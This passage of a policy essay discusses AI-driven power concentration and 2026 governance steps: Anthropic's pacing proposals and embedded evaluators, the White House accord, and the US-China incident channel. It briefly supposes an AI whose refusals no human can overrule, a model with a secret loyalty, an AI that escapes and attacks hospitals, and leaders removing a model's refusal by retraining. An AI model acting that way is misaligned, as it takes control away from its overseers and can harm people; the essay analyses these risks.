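The easiest way to defect would be to train the refusal out of the model. Developers can retrain any model whose weights they hold, so the safeguard would bind only a leader that could not access the weights on its own. Forethought's split encryption would help prevent such access, and its treaty aims for models that nobody could realistically make unsafe. But a leader could also use the model that is loyal to nobody for ordinary work and secretly build a second, obedient one.

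The rules would also be hard to write. Governments often describe an attack as defence, and an AI would have to decide whether finding a rival's submarines was a step towards ruling that rival. If the AI refused too often, its own country might be defenceless against a rival with a less scrupulous AI. If no human could overrule its judgements, the AI would hold a veto over governments.

### What changed in 2026?

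#### Pacing the frontier

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps: external evaluators in each company, coordination between companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with evaluators, who are to have access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Their job is to check safety practices and report incidents, and they have no veto. They could still affect the distribution of power indirectly if they discovered a secret loyalty in a model or revealed how far ahead a company was.

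The third step would go further. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The ban concerns safety, while a full pause would stop either country from gaining a DSA. But Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead. He supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and strengthening protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China would then be asked to slow down with no assurance that it could later resist the United States.

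In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". The wording is propaganda, but the objection has some merit, because chip controls reduce *L* for Americans by increasing it for the Chinese.

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors. He repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on future models, except for safety research, and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

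This limit would affect power more than the evaluators would. Even if training took no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six generations of AI a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's present rule. So a company could not turn a small lead into a huge one within weeks. However, an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, and Congress could repeal the law if it decided it wanted a DSA.

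Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, a six-week delay would reduce the American lead by up to six weeks. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to draw on. If their progress slowed by half, the lead would shrink by only three weeks. American rivals have less reason to wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

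Critics disagree about who would gain power from pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI company Argil, worries instead that Amodei would give officials a kill switch without explaining who would restrain them. Both critics identify a gap in the plan, since neither a company's promise nor an American law would give foreign countries a say.

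#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei sees it as supporting steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

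The accord covers safety and oversight within companies. It is voluntary, so a company that pulled ahead could withdraw, and it gives no veto to rival companies or foreign governments. An auditor might make it harder for a company's managers to take over in secret, but could do little to stop a government that wanted to use the company's AI against another country.

#### The US-China dialogue

The US and China agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both parts of the agreement, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* But in its announcement, the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents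 it would cover, or what each side would disclose, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

In November Bessent said the countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other.

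The dialogue so far concerns communication and safety. It could prevent a war if, for example, one country's AI escaped and attacked the other's hospitals, and the victim mistook this for a deliberate attack. But it doesn't require either side to reveal how capable its unreleased models are, or give either side any power to stop the other from building AGI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
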